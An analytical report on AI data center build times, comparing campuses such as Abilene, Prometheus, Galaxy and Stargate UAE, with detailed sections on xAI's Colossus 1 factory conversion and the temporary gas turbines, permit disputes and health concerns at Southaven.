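Prometheus has the longest interval in the table, and the hardest to interpret. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) describes it as an ordinary data center, begun in 2017, that Meta turned to AI in early 2025. According to its *Changelog*, Epoch AI removed five of the ordinary buildings and the first tent from its count in April 2026, after an industry expert said that Meta had not refitted the five buildings for the AI cluster. The record now starts with land clearing in April 2022. The first AI building took 42 months from that date and less than ten from the change of purpose, but neither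 figure measures the build time of a new AI campus.

Meta's tents give a cleaner measure of build time because they are purpose-built. According to Baxtel's *Meta*, city permits show that construction on a southern row of six tents began between April and August 2025. Four of the six were running by August 31, 2026, roughly 12 to 17 months later.

The evidence for that date is better than for most. An infrared drone video showed hot roof vents on four tents and none on the other two. At the power plant next door, 139 MW of the 200 MW of turbine capacity was running. So about two-thirds of both the tents and the power plant were in use. Before the video, Epoch AI had assumed that the row was working in May, allowing a few months for commissioning after the buildings looked nearly finished in January.

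Power was the slowest part of the build here. In late August, twelve more tents at the north end of the campus appeared complete, but no gas turbines were running to supply them. Epoch AI expected six of the tents to start operating by the end of November, 18 months after land clearing began at that end of the site. The other six must wait for a third power plant, and Epoch AI's conservative estimate for their start is July 2028, nearly two years after they appeared complete.

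### China and the Gulf

No Chinese or Gulf site in Epoch AI's data was near a gigawatt by late 2026, so the fairest comparison is with the first stage of an American campus. The next table compares Abilene's first building with Envision's Galaxy campus in Inner Mongolia, an Alibaba site at Zhangbei in Hebei province, and Stargate UAE in Abu Dhabi. The last column shows how much computing capacity each has, or is expected to have, relative to its power.

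| Site | First stage, IT power (MW) | Months from start | Basis | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene | 103 | 16 | Observed | 1,230 |
| Galaxy | about 120 | 12–19 | Reported | 410 |
| Zhangbei (retrofit) | 85 | 14 | Observed | 190 |
| Stargate UAE | 200 | 18 | Projected | 1,260 |

#### Galaxy and Zhangbei

Tom's Hardware's *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus to rival US Stargate* reports that Envision, a Chinese energy company, built the first 120 MW of its Galaxy campus in the city of Ulanqab in less than a year, at a fifth of the cost of comparable US projects. These findings come from the research firm SemiAnalysis, whose analysts visited in September 2026. Galaxy is planned to reach 800 MW in four phases, for two unnamed internet companies.

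Other dates suggest a longer build. Data Center Map's *Envision Galaxy Campus* lists construction as scheduled from April 2025. Envision commissioned the first phase in August 2026, according to Enerdata's *Envision commissions 2 GW AI data centre in Inner Mongolia (China)* (2026), which would mean a build of 16 months. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* dates operation to November 1, at 118 MW, which would mean 19 months. However, the April date was only a scheduled start, and work may have begun later. If crews began in the late summer of 2025, "less than a year" is accurate up to commissioning. Depending on the dates used, Galaxy took between four months less and three months more than Abilene for a similar amount of power.

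The low cost is harder to check. Epoch AI's estimate of $4.5 billion for the first phase is about $38 million per megawatt, the same as its figure for Abilene. Epoch AI seems to apply one cost per megawatt everywhere, so its estimate neither supports nor contradicts SemiAnalysis's claim.

Envision avoided some of the usual wait for electricity by building wind farms and battery storage alongside the campus. Enerdata reports that renewable generation supplies the first phase directly. The site is in a high-tech development zone, which may have made land and permits easier to get, but it isn't clear how long the approvals took.

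Alibaba's work at Zhangbei shows that existing buildings do not always save much time. The company began installing new chillers there in July 2024. The first three buildings were ready 14 months later, in September 2025, and three more were ready in January 2026, bringing the total to 169 MW. Epoch AI inferred that power and cooling were both in place by September because a large substation was visibly connected to transmission lines. It dated the later three buildings from smaller clues, such as snow in the fans of some chillers in a December image. Warm air from a working chiller would have melted the snow, which suggested that these were switched off.

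#### Chips as the limit in China

Huawei's site at Horinger, also in Inner Mongolia, is better evidence about chips than about construction speed. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* lists it at 170 MW of IT power and 81,000 H100-equivalents, using Huawei's own Ascend chips. In early November, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put this at 7 percent of Colossus 2's computing capacity. Since Colossus 2's latest expansion, Horinger has had about 5.5 percent as much computing capacity and nearly 14 percent as much power. Epoch AI expects Horinger's power to double by early 2028 but its computing capacity to grow by only about three-quarters.

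Horinger's low computing capacity per megawatt is not unusual for China. A larger site nearby, which Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* tentatively links to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has 221 MW and 123,000 H100-equivalents. It has less than half as much computing capacity per megawatt as Abilene. Matching New Carlisle's 818,000 H100-equivalents with Horinger's mix of chips would take about 1.7 GW of IT power.

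It would also need the chips, and Huawei can make relatively few. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026. That lead should shrink to 11 times in 2028 as Chinese production grows. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing per gigabyte of memory should grow from almost 3 times to 9. Multiplying the two gives

2026: 73 × 3 ≈ 220

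2028: 11 × 9 ≈ 100

Nvidia's output of computing capacity would therefore fall from roughly 220 times Huawei's to 100 times. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates a gap of the same order. It finds that even if Huawei's production increased a hundredfold by 2027, it would be less than half of Nvidia's.

Imports could change this quickly. Alibaba's Zhangbei site already uses Nvidia's H20, a chip with much less computing power than the H100. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that three million of Nvidia's more powerful H200 chips, exported in 2026, would give China more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029. That would be enough for some of the world's largest AI data centers. The Council argues for keeping export controls, so it has reason to stress the chips' effect, but its estimate is consistent with the low computing capacity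 of the Chinese sites. A Chinese developer may have its building shell and power ready in little more than a year and still have to wait for chips.

#### Stargate UAE

The Emirati technology company G42 probably owns the chips at Stargate UAE, and OpenAI is to use them. Crews began clearing land for the first two buildings on June 9, 2025, and had partly built them by mid-November. In the September 2026 dataset that Globaia republished, Epoch AI projected that the site would have 200 MW of IT power by December 1, 2026, 18 months after clearing began. By that date, Epoch AI's latest dated observation of the site was more than a year old, so the opening remains unconfirmed.

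Eighteen months would be fast even compared with the American Stargate sites. Epoch AI expects the first building in Shackelford County, Texas, to take 24 months, with land clearing there having begun two months after Abu Dhabi's. Its UAE estimate relies on a comparison with a similar data center in the emirate of Ajman, which was more than a year behind schedule and also due in December 2026. In November 2025, the Stargate buildings in Abu Dhabi appeared to be three to six months behind the one in Ajman but were progressing faster.

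Epoch AI's median estimate is that the site will reach 1 GW of IT power in January 2028, in month 31. New Carlisle took about 32 months to reach the same level. On an optimistic schedule, eight more 100 MW buildings would have started together in December 2025 and finished within 18 months, bringing the site to 1 GW by the third quarter of 2027. Epoch AI allowed more time because developers usually stagger the work, as Crusoe did at Abilene, and because it had seen no clear sign of construction beyond the first two buildings.

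Less is known about the site's permits and power supply, and the dataset lists no energy provider. The first stage is expected to use 100,000 Nvidia B300 chips, and the rest 200,000 chips from Nvidia's newer Rubin generation. Nvidia's investment in the project may help with supply, but the company's most advanced chips are subject to US export controls, so the schedule in Abu Dhabi depends partly on US government decisions.

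## Shortening the building phase: Colossus 1's reused factory, tents and prefabricated halls

New Carlisle and Abilene, the two fastest of the big new American campuses, each took 16 months to open. xAI says it had 100,000 chips working at Colossus 1, its first Memphis site, after 122 days. The company moved into an empty factory, which accounts for about half of the difference. Other companies have tried to speed up construction with tents, factory-made equipment and repeated designs, and have generally saved less time.

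### How xAI filled an empty factory

xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute* puts the original estimate for the project at 24 months. Buntz (2025), in *How xAI turned a factory shell into an AI ‘Colossus’*, gives the quotes for new construction as 18 to 24 months, drawing on a livestream by Musk and senior staff. xAI rejected them and looked for an existing building.

xAI chose a plant in southwest Memphis where Electrolux had made household appliances until 2020. According to the local television station WREG, the building had 750,000 square feet of space and many companies had come to see it. *xAi Project Quick Facts*, a fact sheet from the city utility MLGW, lists an existing gas main, a water main and a substation next door. The water main had 2 million gallons a day of spare capacity, about twice what xAI needed.

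The electricity supply was much less useful. MLGW's *Community Q&A on xAI* (2024) shows that only 8 MW was available immediately, though Buntz gives 15 MW. Epoch AI's figures for the site imply about 1.2 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, so 8 MW would run about 6,500 chips, with nothing left for cooling. MLGW planned to add circuit breakers, at a cost of $760,000, to raise the substation's capacity to 50 MW by August 1, 2024. Even that would have supplied only about 40,000 chips, so xAI leased gas generators to make up the shortfall.

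Much of the work happened at the same time. While the utility was upgrading the substation, xAI brought in its generators and rented a quarter of the country's mobile cooling capacity, by Buntz's account. Patrick Kennedy, a technology journalist, visited the site during construction and again after the halls were running. Kennedy (2024), in *Inside the 100K GPU xAI Colossus Cluster that Supermicro Helped Build*, describes crews hauling huge power cables and a surge of specialists working side by side. Supermicro, which supplied many of the servers, sponsored the article, and Musk's team approved the visit, so it is better evidence on the equipment than on how smoothly the work went.

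The racks arrived with much of their cooling built in. Each Supermicro rack held eight liquid-cooled servers with eight H100s apiece, plus a unit at the bottom that pumped coolant through them. A radiator in the rear door removed the remaining heat. Because the racks added almost no heat to the room, xAI did not have to fit large air handlers into the former appliance factory, though it still needed water pipes and outdoor chillers. About half the racks came from Dell, according to the supercomputing researcher Glenn Lockwood, so xAI did not depend on a single supplier.

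Buying tens of thousands of chips normally takes about half a year, which could easily have delayed the project. Hetzner (2024), in *Elon Musk’s just fired up Colossus*, reports that xAI had a head start because it took chips already delivered to Tesla, Musk's car company. An owner without a sister company that had such chips could not do the same.

Training began 19 days after the first rack rolled into the building, according to NVIDIA (2024). Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk is doubling the world's largest AI GPU cluster* (2024) mistook this for the time needed to set up the whole supercomputer.

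### What the 122 days measure

On September 2, 2024, Musk wrote that xAI had brought the 100,000-chip cluster online that weekend, 122 days "from start to finish". Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk fires up the most powerful AI training cluster* (2024) reported that Musk had already announced the start of training in July. Greater Memphis Chamber's *xAI Marks Its Spot in Memphis* gives another date for when the cluster went live. Counting back 122 days from each of these dates gives a different start date.

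| Finish | Date in 2024 | Start, 122 days earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Musk announces the start of training | July 22 | March 22 |
| Chamber's date for going live | August 8 | April 8 |
| Musk announces 100,000 chips online | September 2 | May 3 |

The May start has the best support because Musk's post ties the 122 days to the September milestone, and xAI's timeline puts groundbreaking in May. An April start would fit *During xAi's Grok 3 Presentation*, an account on the fan site TeslaMagz that puts the decision to build in April. The Chamber describes its August date as 122 days after the project's announcement, but the announcement was on June 5, only 64 days earlier.

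The July milestone was real, but it covered only part of the cluster. Data Center Dynamics' *xAI's Memphis Supercluster has gone live* cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that xAI had around 32,000 chips at the time. Epoch AI puts the number running on August 11 at 25,000, which would be exactly one of the site's four halls. To reach 100,000 by September 2, xAI would then have had to start up about 3,400 more chips every day. That is possible if the racks were already in place and waiting for power or testing. But Epoch's date for the full 100,000 matches the date of Musk's post, so it probably isn't independent confirmation. Kennedy later found all four halls running.

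If training did begin on July 22, the first rack arrived around July 3. xAI would then have spent 61 days from May 3 preparing the building for computers and another 61 installing and starting them. At 64 chips to a rack, 100,000 chips fill about 1,560 racks, so crews must have installed an average of around 26 racks a day during the second 61 days.

The count leaves out at least two months of preparation. A Chamber official told WREG that on March 3 xAI was already looking for a city where it could be running by June 1. Surrett's *Behind the Musk deal* dates a video call between Musk and the head of the Chamber to March 10. xAI reached 100,000 chips 183 days (six months) after March 3, three months later than its original target. Hetzner, who says xAI selected the site only in June, seems to confuse the choice with the public announcement.

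*The Factory That Changed Everything*, a newsletter article, gives an even longer but less convincing timeline. It reports that a holding company bought the plant for $35 million in December 2023, and concludes that xAI had been building there for six months by June. But according to the Chamber, xAI was still looking for a city in March. Lockwood describes the plant as leased to xAI, so the buyer may have been the landlord.

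The cluster still lacked its permanent power supply in September. The Greater Memphis Chamber's *Temporary Natural Gas Turbines Being Demobilized and Removed Over Next Two Months* (2025) dates "full operational capability" for the first phase to May 1, 2025, when a new substation brought its grid supply to 150 MW. That was 363 days after the May start. September is the better end date for an owner who wants computing back as soon as possible, but the project took a year if the owner also needs a power supply that regulators and neighbors will accept for years.

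The cluster built in 122 days was also small. At 1.2 kilowatts per chip, 100,000 chips need about 120 MW of IT power, and the utility expected the site to draw up to 150 MW. A gigawatt would take about seven or eight such clusters. Colossus 1 is therefore best compared with the 103 MW first building at Abilene.

### Twice the chips, in 92 days or 168

xAI says it doubled the cluster to 200,000 chips in another 92 days. The Chamber's dates match this exactly, with 100,000 chips on September 3 and 200,000 on December 4. But Epoch AI dates the 200,000 to February 17, 2025, which is 168 days after Musk's post. xAI's own timeline also puts full scale in February, 276 days after groundbreaking. Taking away the first 122 days leaves 154 for the doubling.

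The chips may have been in the building in December but in full use only by February. That is more likely than the 92 days having started later than September, when work on the expansion began, because NVIDIA described the doubling as already under way on October 28, at least 98 days before the February dates. Epoch AI's date could also be a little late. It is one day before Buntz's article about the livestream, so it may reflect when xAI described the larger cluster rather than when the last chip started.

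Another 100,000 chips at the same power per chip would add about 120 MW. That is about 40 MW a month if spread over 92 days, or about 22 MW a month over 168 days. The five large campuses compared earlier added between 36 and 55 MW a month once their first buildings were open. So even on xAI's figures, Colossus 1 grew no faster than those campuses, although it started exceptionally soon.

### How well the cluster ran

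Colossus 1 started quickly but did not run smoothly. Buntz reports mismatched firmware (the basic software that starts each server), tangled network cables and bit flips, in which a single stored digit changes by accident. One such error can disrupt a training run across 100,000 chips. Engineers unplugged cables to test stability and rerouted connections as they went. Buying racks from two suppliers may have added to the firmware trouble, but Buntz doesn't say so.

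Power swings were another problem. When thousands of chips pause to exchange results, their power demand falls and then jumps within milliseconds. Kennedy reports that the jumps strained the installation enough that xAI put Megapacks, Tesla's large batteries, between the power supply and the computers to smooth them.

None of these accounts gives the cluster's chip utilization, meaning the share of the chips' theoretical computing speed that training jobs used. NVIDIA's announcement reports 95 percent data throughput on the network, which NVIDIA sells, compared with 60 percent for standard Ethernet. But the network can reach that throughput while chips are idle because of storage, software or a failed server.

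Utilization matters because 100,000 chips running at 20 percent do the same work as 50,000 at 40 percent. Lockwood also repeats a rumor that xAI did not design the four halls to run as a single system. Musk and NVIDIA both describe one connected cluster, so the rumor needs better evidence before anyone relies on it.

The best sign that the cluster worked is that xAI trained its Grok 3 model there. xAI presented the model in February 2025, about seven months after training began in Memphis. Musk had hoped to release it by December 2024, but the delay was short and may have had nothing to do with the hardware.

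### How much time the factory saved

SpaceX credits the reuse of a factory shell for the time saved on Colossus 1, according to the summary of its stock market filing in Eka VC's *50 interesting things for climate & health in the SpaceX S-1* (2026). The filing gives about two years as the industry benchmark for a new 100 MW data center on cleared land. Writers often credit the whole saving to xAI's speed instead. For example, *xAI's Colossus 2* (Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025) describes Colossus 1 as built "from scratch" in 122 days.

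Abilene allows a more exact comparison, because its first building has a similar amount of power and Cleanview dated each stage.

| Stage | Abilene, first building (months) | Colossus 1, first 100,000 chips (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Groundwork and shell | 6 | 0 |
| Finished shell to first racks | 6 | 2 |
| First racks to full use | 3–4 | 2 |
| Total | 16 | 4 |

Having an existing shell accounts for about six of the twelve months saved. Another four came from getting the first racks in sooner after the building was ready. Leased cooling and generators explain some of those four months, but Abilene also had to wait for a new generation of Nvidia racks, while xAI used H100s, which had been on sale for some time. Installation was also faster, but this saved the least time.

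Reusing an existing building does not guarantee a fast build. Alibaba's conversion at Zhangbei took 14 months. Converting a factory can also save very little time if the nearest substation has no spare capacity and there is no gas main.

xAI and its hosts also saved time on public discussion. NPR (2024) reports that the mayor, the Chamber and the utilities knew about the project, while several city council members learned of it the night before the announcement or on the day itself. When reporters asked where the supercomputer would be, the head of the Chamber cited "global security concerns" and declined to answer. Opposition came afterward, much of it over the gas turbines.

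### Meta's tents

Meta had no empty factory at Prometheus, so it put up tents to shorten the shell stage. At one Meta tent site, SynMax measured eight weeks from land clearing to first structures, a step that took about three months at Abilene. The southern row of six tents at Prometheus was nearly finished five to nine months after construction began. Abilene's first shell took six to seven months, so the tents had no clear advantage by that stage.

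A drone filmed four of the tents in use 12 to 17 months after work began, about the same as the 16 months Abilene took. The tents could have started running before they were filmed. If they started running in May, the build took 9 to 13 months, three to seven months less than Abilene. Meta also needs four tents to match the power of one Abilene building.

Putting up a shell quickly doesn't help if there is no power for it. The six northern tents at Prometheus that must wait for a third power plant would hold about 156 MW of computers, more than Colossus 1 had in September 2024. Building them quickly has gained Meta nothing so far. It may not have cost much either, if Meta sends the chips to halls that already have power, because an empty tent is cheap compared with the chips it could hold.

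### Factory-made modules, repeated designs and less backup

A module is a piece of the data center that a factory assembles and tests before delivery, such as a cooling unit, a room of electrical gear or a complete rack. The Supermicro racks at Colossus 1 were modules in this sense. Data Center Frontier's *xAI’s AI Factories* argues that xAI made the rack, rather than the room, its unit of design. A factory can then build and test racks while crews on site are still laying pipes.

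The saving depends on the rest of the schedule. In the invented example used earlier, the shell took 14 months, power 24 and chips 10, with five months of final work, for a total of 29 months. Moving two of those five months into a factory brings the total down to

max(14, 24, 10) + 3 = 27 months.

But modules have delivery times of their own. If they take 26 months to arrive, the total becomes

max(14, 24, 10, 26) + 3 = 29 months,

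and the developer has gained nothing. McKinsey's estimate for better construction in general is a saving of 10 to 20 percent, which on a two-year project comes to between two and five months.

An owner who orders modules early must also settle the design early, possibly before knowing which chips it will use. A finished cooling module for the wrong rack is worth little, whereas crews building on site can still change pipes they haven't installed.

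Repeating a whole building design does not always make a campus open quickly. Ridgeland took much longer to open than New Carlisle, though their buildings are similar. The benefit is clearer after a campus opens, because crews can move straight to the next identical building. New Carlisle and Abilene each added buildings at average intervals of less than two months. However, a flaw in a repeated design can turn up in every building.

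Builders can also simplify the work by leaving out some backup equipment, so that crews have fewer diesel generators to install, connect and test. Training needs less protection against outages than a hospital's records or a bank's payments, because the software regularly saves its progress and can resume from the last saved copy.

xAI planned for interruptions at Colossus 1. It joined a program under which it cuts its consumption when the grid is short of power, and by May 2025 it had 150 MW of batteries to help it through these periods and through outages. MLGW describes typical events as lasting two to four hours, a few times a year. Five four-hour stops would cost 20 hours, or about 0.2 percent of the year, plus the time to restart the jobs. An owner might gladly accept that to open a month sooner. A long blackout would be a different matter, since batteries run down in hours.

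However, generators may not often delay an opening. At Microsoft's Wisconsin site, the generators looked complete about seven months before the company announced that the first building was going live, so leaving them out would probably not have opened it sooner.

### From a finished roof to working computers

Shortcuts that speed up construction of the shell still leave the work inside it to be done. Epoch AI usually allows five months for that work, but the few cases with better evidence suggest that this is often too short.

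| Building | Roof or exterior complete | Operating | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, first 100,000 chips | Before work began in May 2024 | Sep 2024 | 4, from the start of work |
| Abilene, first building | Dec 2024 | Sep 2025 | 9 |
| Ridgeland, last of the first four | Oct 2025 | By May 2026 | Up to 7.5 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Building 4 | Most of the roof by Oct 2025 | Jun 2026 (estimated) | At least 7 |
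| Prometheus, four southern tents | Nearly finished in Jan 2026 | By Aug 2026 | Up to 7 |
| Prometheus, six northern tents | By Aug 2026 | Nov 2026 (expected) | At least 3 |
| Prometheus, six more northern tents | By Aug 2026 | Jul 2028 (projected) | At least 23 |

Ridgeland and the southern tents could still fit the five-month rule, because analysts know when they saw the buildings running but not when they started running. Abilene and Atlanta do not fit it, because each building stood for at least two months longer than the rule allows before opening. Some of Epoch AI's estimated opening dates for other sites may therefore be too early by a similar amount.

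The interval is also a poor measure of how long the indoor work takes. Abilene's first building spent six of its nine months waiting for racks or being prepared for them, and the last six tents at Prometheus mainly need a power plant, not more electricians. At Colossus 1, where chips, cooling and temporary power arrived within weeks of each other, the same work took four months.

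## Shortening the wait for power: temporary gas turbines and batteries

When xAI opened Colossus 1 in 2024, the Memphis utility could initially supply only 8 MW, so the company brought in generators on trailers. It would otherwise have had to wait years for enough grid power, according to Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2*. xAI has since used the same approach on a much larger scale in Southaven, Mississippi, where gas turbines supply all the electricity for Colossus 2.

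### How a campus runs without the grid

A gas turbine compresses air, burns gas in it and uses the hot exhaust to spin a generator. Many trailer-mounted models are adapted jet engines, which produce a lot of power for their weight. The plaintiffs in the lawsuit over the Southaven turbines put each one at more than 200,000 pounds and 100 feet in length, according to a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Crews park the trailers on prepared ground and connect them to gas, cables and controls, which takes far less work than building a power station.

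Turbines of this kind, which turn roughly 36 percent of the energy in gas into electricity, need about 220 million cubic feet of gas a day to generate a gigawatt. A site without a suitable pipeline must wait for one, and if the gas pressure is too low, it also needs compressors. Cleanview describes the Southaven plant as served only by a small domestic gas line, which is hard to reconcile with more than a gigawatt of turbines.

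Each generator produces electricity at medium voltage, typically around 14 kilovolts. Switchgear connects the generators, and a control system keeps them synchronized. If the power has to travel far, transformers raise the voltage at the plant and others lower it at the data halls. The Southaven plant is about a mile from Colossus 2 and sends power over medium-voltage lines, so xAI may have avoided the wait of several years for the largest transformers.

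Burning gas at high temperature also makes nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form smog. The simplest way to reduce them is to cool the flame by injecting purified water. Selective catalytic reduction (SCR) removes much more. It adds ammonia to the exhaust, which then passes over a catalyst that turns the nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water. A second catalyst removes carbon monoxide.

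Batteries protect the system from the sudden power swings of a training load. A large grid barely notices them, but a few turbines on their own do. When the load suddenly falls, they speed up, and the frequency of the current rises with them. The initial rate is

f × ΔP ÷ (2 × H × S)

where f is the normal frequency (60 hertz in the United States), ΔP is the change in load and S is the capacity of the running generators. H is the number of seconds for which the spinning machines could supply full power from their stored motion alone. Suppose that turbines with 150 MW of capacity and an H of 3 seconds lose 75 MW of load:

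60 × 75 ÷ (2 × 3 × 150) = 5 hertz per second.

Protective equipment usually disconnects generators when the frequency is off by a few hertz, so the site could lose power within about a second. A battery can absorb the 75 MW almost instantly and return it when the chips resume. Ten seconds at 75 MW is 0.2 megawatt-hours, so the battery needs high power but very little storage. Powering the site through an outage of several hours takes far more storage.

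### How many turbines a gigawatt takes

The Mississippi Commission on Environmental Quality's *Agreed Order* (2026), a settlement between the state and xAI's subsidiary MZX Tech, lists every temporary turbine at Southaven. The smallest, Solar's SMT-130, has a nameplate capacity of 16.5 MW but is expected to produce only 13 MW at the site. Most of the others, GE Vernova TM2500s and Mitsubishi FT8s, produce 20 to 30 MW each. The permanent plant will include 50 MW ProEnergy units.

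An owner also needs spares, because turbines break down and need maintenance. The table assumes that each turbine is out of service 5 percent of the time, independently of the others, and that the owner wants full power at least 95 percent of the time.

| Output per turbine (MW) | 150 MW, no spares | 150 MW, with spares | 1 GW, no spares | 1 GW, with spares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 12 | 14 | 77 | 85 |
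| 30 | 5 | 6 | 34 | 38 |
| 50 | 3 | 4 | 20 | 23 |

Large fleets need proportionally fewer spare turbines, but they still need some, because all 34 of the 30 MW turbines would be working at once only 17 percent of the time.

The real requirement is probably higher, because the state's output figures assume a temperature of 59°F. Turbines produce less power in hot weather because the air is thinner, and that is also when cooling equipment uses the most. Spare turbines also don't help if the gas supply fails.

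### Memphis: the turbines that left and the ones that stayed

Mobile generators from the rental company VoltaGrid began arriving at Colossus 1 in June 2024, according to Cleanview's timeline, and xAI added more as the cluster grew. In 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, a nonprofit legal group, counted 35 turbines in aerial photographs.

The computers would probably have needed fewer than 35 turbines. At 1.2 kilowatts of IT power per chip, 200,000 chips need 240 MW, or about 336 MW of facility power at Epoch AI's default ratio of 1.4 between facility and IT power. The upgraded substation supplied 50 MW, so xAI had to generate the other 286 MW itself. That would take 22 SMT-130s running at 13 MW each, with none in reserve. The 35 may have included spares and smaller units.

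Residents of Boxtown, a historically Black neighborhood nearby, fought the turbines, which had no air permits. In July 2025, Shelby County permitted 15 SMT-130 turbines, fewer than half the number in the photographs.

By then the grid supply had increased. The first new substation raised it to 150 MW in May 2025, and the Greater Memphis Chamber announced that temporary turbines would be removed over the following two months. xAI had asked for another 150 MW. Based on satellite images, Cleanview believes a second substation has since raised the total to 300 MW.

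Twelve SMT-130s were still there in May 2026, with about 198 MW of combined capacity. Epoch AI lists 340 MW of IT power at Colossus 1, or about 476 MW of facility power at the same ratio. The grid alone would fall about 176 MW short of that, which eleven of the twelve turbines could cover at full nameplate power. So after two years xAI had replaced most of its temporary power but probably still needed turbines to run the whole site at full load.

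The batteries stayed too, though their total capacity is uncertain. The Chamber put it at 150 MW in May 2025. Cleanview counts 119 Tesla Megapacks in satellite images, with a capacity of about 120 MW, but its timeline lists 168 Megapacks and 324 MW for May 2025. That works out to nearly twice as much power per battery as in the satellite count, so 120 to 170 MW is a safer estimate. A severe swing of half the site's IT power would be 170 MW, and the batteries could absorb most of it even without the grid.

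### Southaven: 69 turbines in a year

Colossus 2 had no grid power in May 2026. Its electricity comes from a former Duke Energy power plant site just across the state line, which MZX Tech bought in July 2025. On July 25, xAI told the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality that it planned to start with temporary turbines. The department replied four days later that the turbines needed no air permit, and the first three arrived on August 1.

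The next table adds up the units in the state's list. The last three rows follow the order's retirement schedule and assume that xAI removes no units early.

| Date | Temporary turbines on site | Expected output (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| August 29, 2025 | 18 | 364 |
| January 6, 2026 | 27 | 505 |
| May 9, 2026 | 58 | 1,387 |
| July 15, 2026 | 69 | 1,702 |
| August 31, 2026 | 58 | 1,429 |
| January 1, 2027 | 42 | 1,197 |
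| May 9, 2027 | 11 | 315 |
| July 15, 2027 | 0 | 0 |

xAI added almost 150 MW a month on average. The five large American campuses added computers two to three times more slowly once they had opened, even after allowing for cooling and losses. In one stretch of less than seven weeks, from late March to early May 2026, xAI brought in 31 turbines with an output of 882 MW. For an owner that can get hold of turbines, then, power need not be the slowest part of a rebuild.

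Delivery dates slightly overstate how quickly the turbines supplied power. The first 18 turbines were on site by the end of August 2025, but the earliest evidence that all of them were powering the data center is from November.

The state's list can also be used to check counts made from above. Cleanview counted 59 turbines in mid-May 2026, one more than were on the list. The plaintiffs in the lawsuit counted 33 in a photograph from April 14, when the list had 37.

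The temporary fleet is supposed to be replaced by 41 permanent turbines totaling about 1.2 GW. MZX Tech applied for their permit in August 2025 and got it in March 2026, but none of the turbines were in place by mid-May. According to the state order, supply-chain problems delayed some of them. The permanent plant is due to be finished in early 2027, according to court documents cited in Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026).

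Hardiman (2026), in *SpaceXAI removes 11 controversial turbines from Southaven*, reported that eleven temporary turbines had been removed by August 31, as scheduled. Keeping to the schedule will be harder between late March and early May 2027, when another 31 must stop within seven weeks. MZX Tech has agreed not to bring in any more temporary units. If the permanent turbines are late again, Colossus 2 could have less than a third of the power it needs to run a gigawatt of computers.

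### Whether a turbine on a trailer needs an air permit

Mississippi lets mobile generators run without an air permit for less than a year. The state treated the turbines as mobile because they stay on their trailers, and as temporary because each was to leave within twelve months. In the July 2026 order, the state agreed with MZX Tech that running them without permits had not broken Mississippi's rules. It also let 13 of the SMT-130s stay for more than a year, until the end of December.

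The NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued in April 2026, represented by the nonprofit legal groups Southern Environmental Law Center and Earthjustice. According to the NAACP's *Brief in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), xAI needed one permit to build any new stationary source of pollution and another because the plant was a major source. The second permit would have required the best available pollution controls from the start.

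The two sides disagree mainly about the meaning of "stationary". The lawyers argue that federal law counts a turbine as stationary if it cannot propel itself, even when it sits on a vehicle (Rozier, 2026, *State sets dates to retire temporary xAI turbines*). They also argue that the exemption for portable engines covers much smaller machines. On their reading, how long a turbine stays does not matter.

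The federal government has taken both sides in the dispute over xAI's gas turbines. According to the plaintiffs' account in Earthjustice's *NAACP Asks Court for Emergency Action to Stop Illegal Air Pollution*, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) confirmed in January 2026 that large turbines like xAI's need construction and air permits. In June, the Justice Department filed *The United States’ Motion for Intervention and Dismissal*, asking to join the case and have it dismissed. ESG Dive reports that a Pentagon official supported the motion, arguing that a shutdown would reduce xAI's capacity to train future versions of its Grok model, which the military uses.

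Judge Debra Brown let the government join but ruled that it could not dismiss the suit on its own, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026). The government tried again on October 23, arguing that the suit could not proceed over its objection. A week later Brown rejected xAI's own motion to dismiss. She found that the NAACP had the right to sue and that the turbines were not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's federally approved plan, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026).

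The ruling rejected xAI's main reason for having no permits, but did not decide whether the company had violated the Clean Air Act. The state's order relies on the same reason. Unless a higher court disagrees, other developers can hardly rely on the exemption in Mississippi, and they had no guarantee of it elsewhere.

The NAACP has also asked for an injunction that would stop the turbines before a final judgment. In an October filing to the federal appeals court, described in Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026), xAI warned that Grok "would effectively cease to function" and that the company would lose billions of dollars. xAI has an incentive to stress the damage, but a site with no grid connection would lose most of its computing if its turbines stopped. An owner that restores capacity with temporary turbines therefore risks losing it again if a court orders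 them shut down.

A separate dispute concerns the permanent plant. The NAACP (2026) objected that the state held the permit hearing on Election Day, nearly three hours from the affected neighborhoods. The NAACP and two local groups appealed the permit in April. Ireland (2026), in *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven*, reports that the state board upheld it after a hearing on November 9 and 10.

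That permit took about seven months from application to approval. The fastest of the large new campuses opened its first building 16 months after it began clearing land, so an owner that applied when clearing began would have had the same permit long before opening. The exemption saved time for xAI because Colossus 2 used an existing building and needed power sooner. Permits may take longer in other places, since Mississippi's governor strongly supported the project.

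### Health, noise and the company's answer

The nearest homes are half a mile from the Southaven plant, and an elementary school is about a mile away, according to Earthjustice. Neighbors complain of constant humming and worry about what they are breathing. Some NAACP members describe lost sleep and changed routines. One of them, Robert Tipton, says "I want the truth out" in Earthjustice's *The Battle to Stop the AI Industry’s Illegal Pollution*, and he wants strict guidelines that xAI has to follow.

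The health concern is well founded in general. Nitrogen dioxide irritates the airways, and long exposure can contribute to heart and lung disease. Fine particles raise the risk of early death, and the NAACP's lawyers cite a court finding that no level of them is safe. The American Lung Association gave the surrounding counties on both sides of the state line an F for ozone in 2026.

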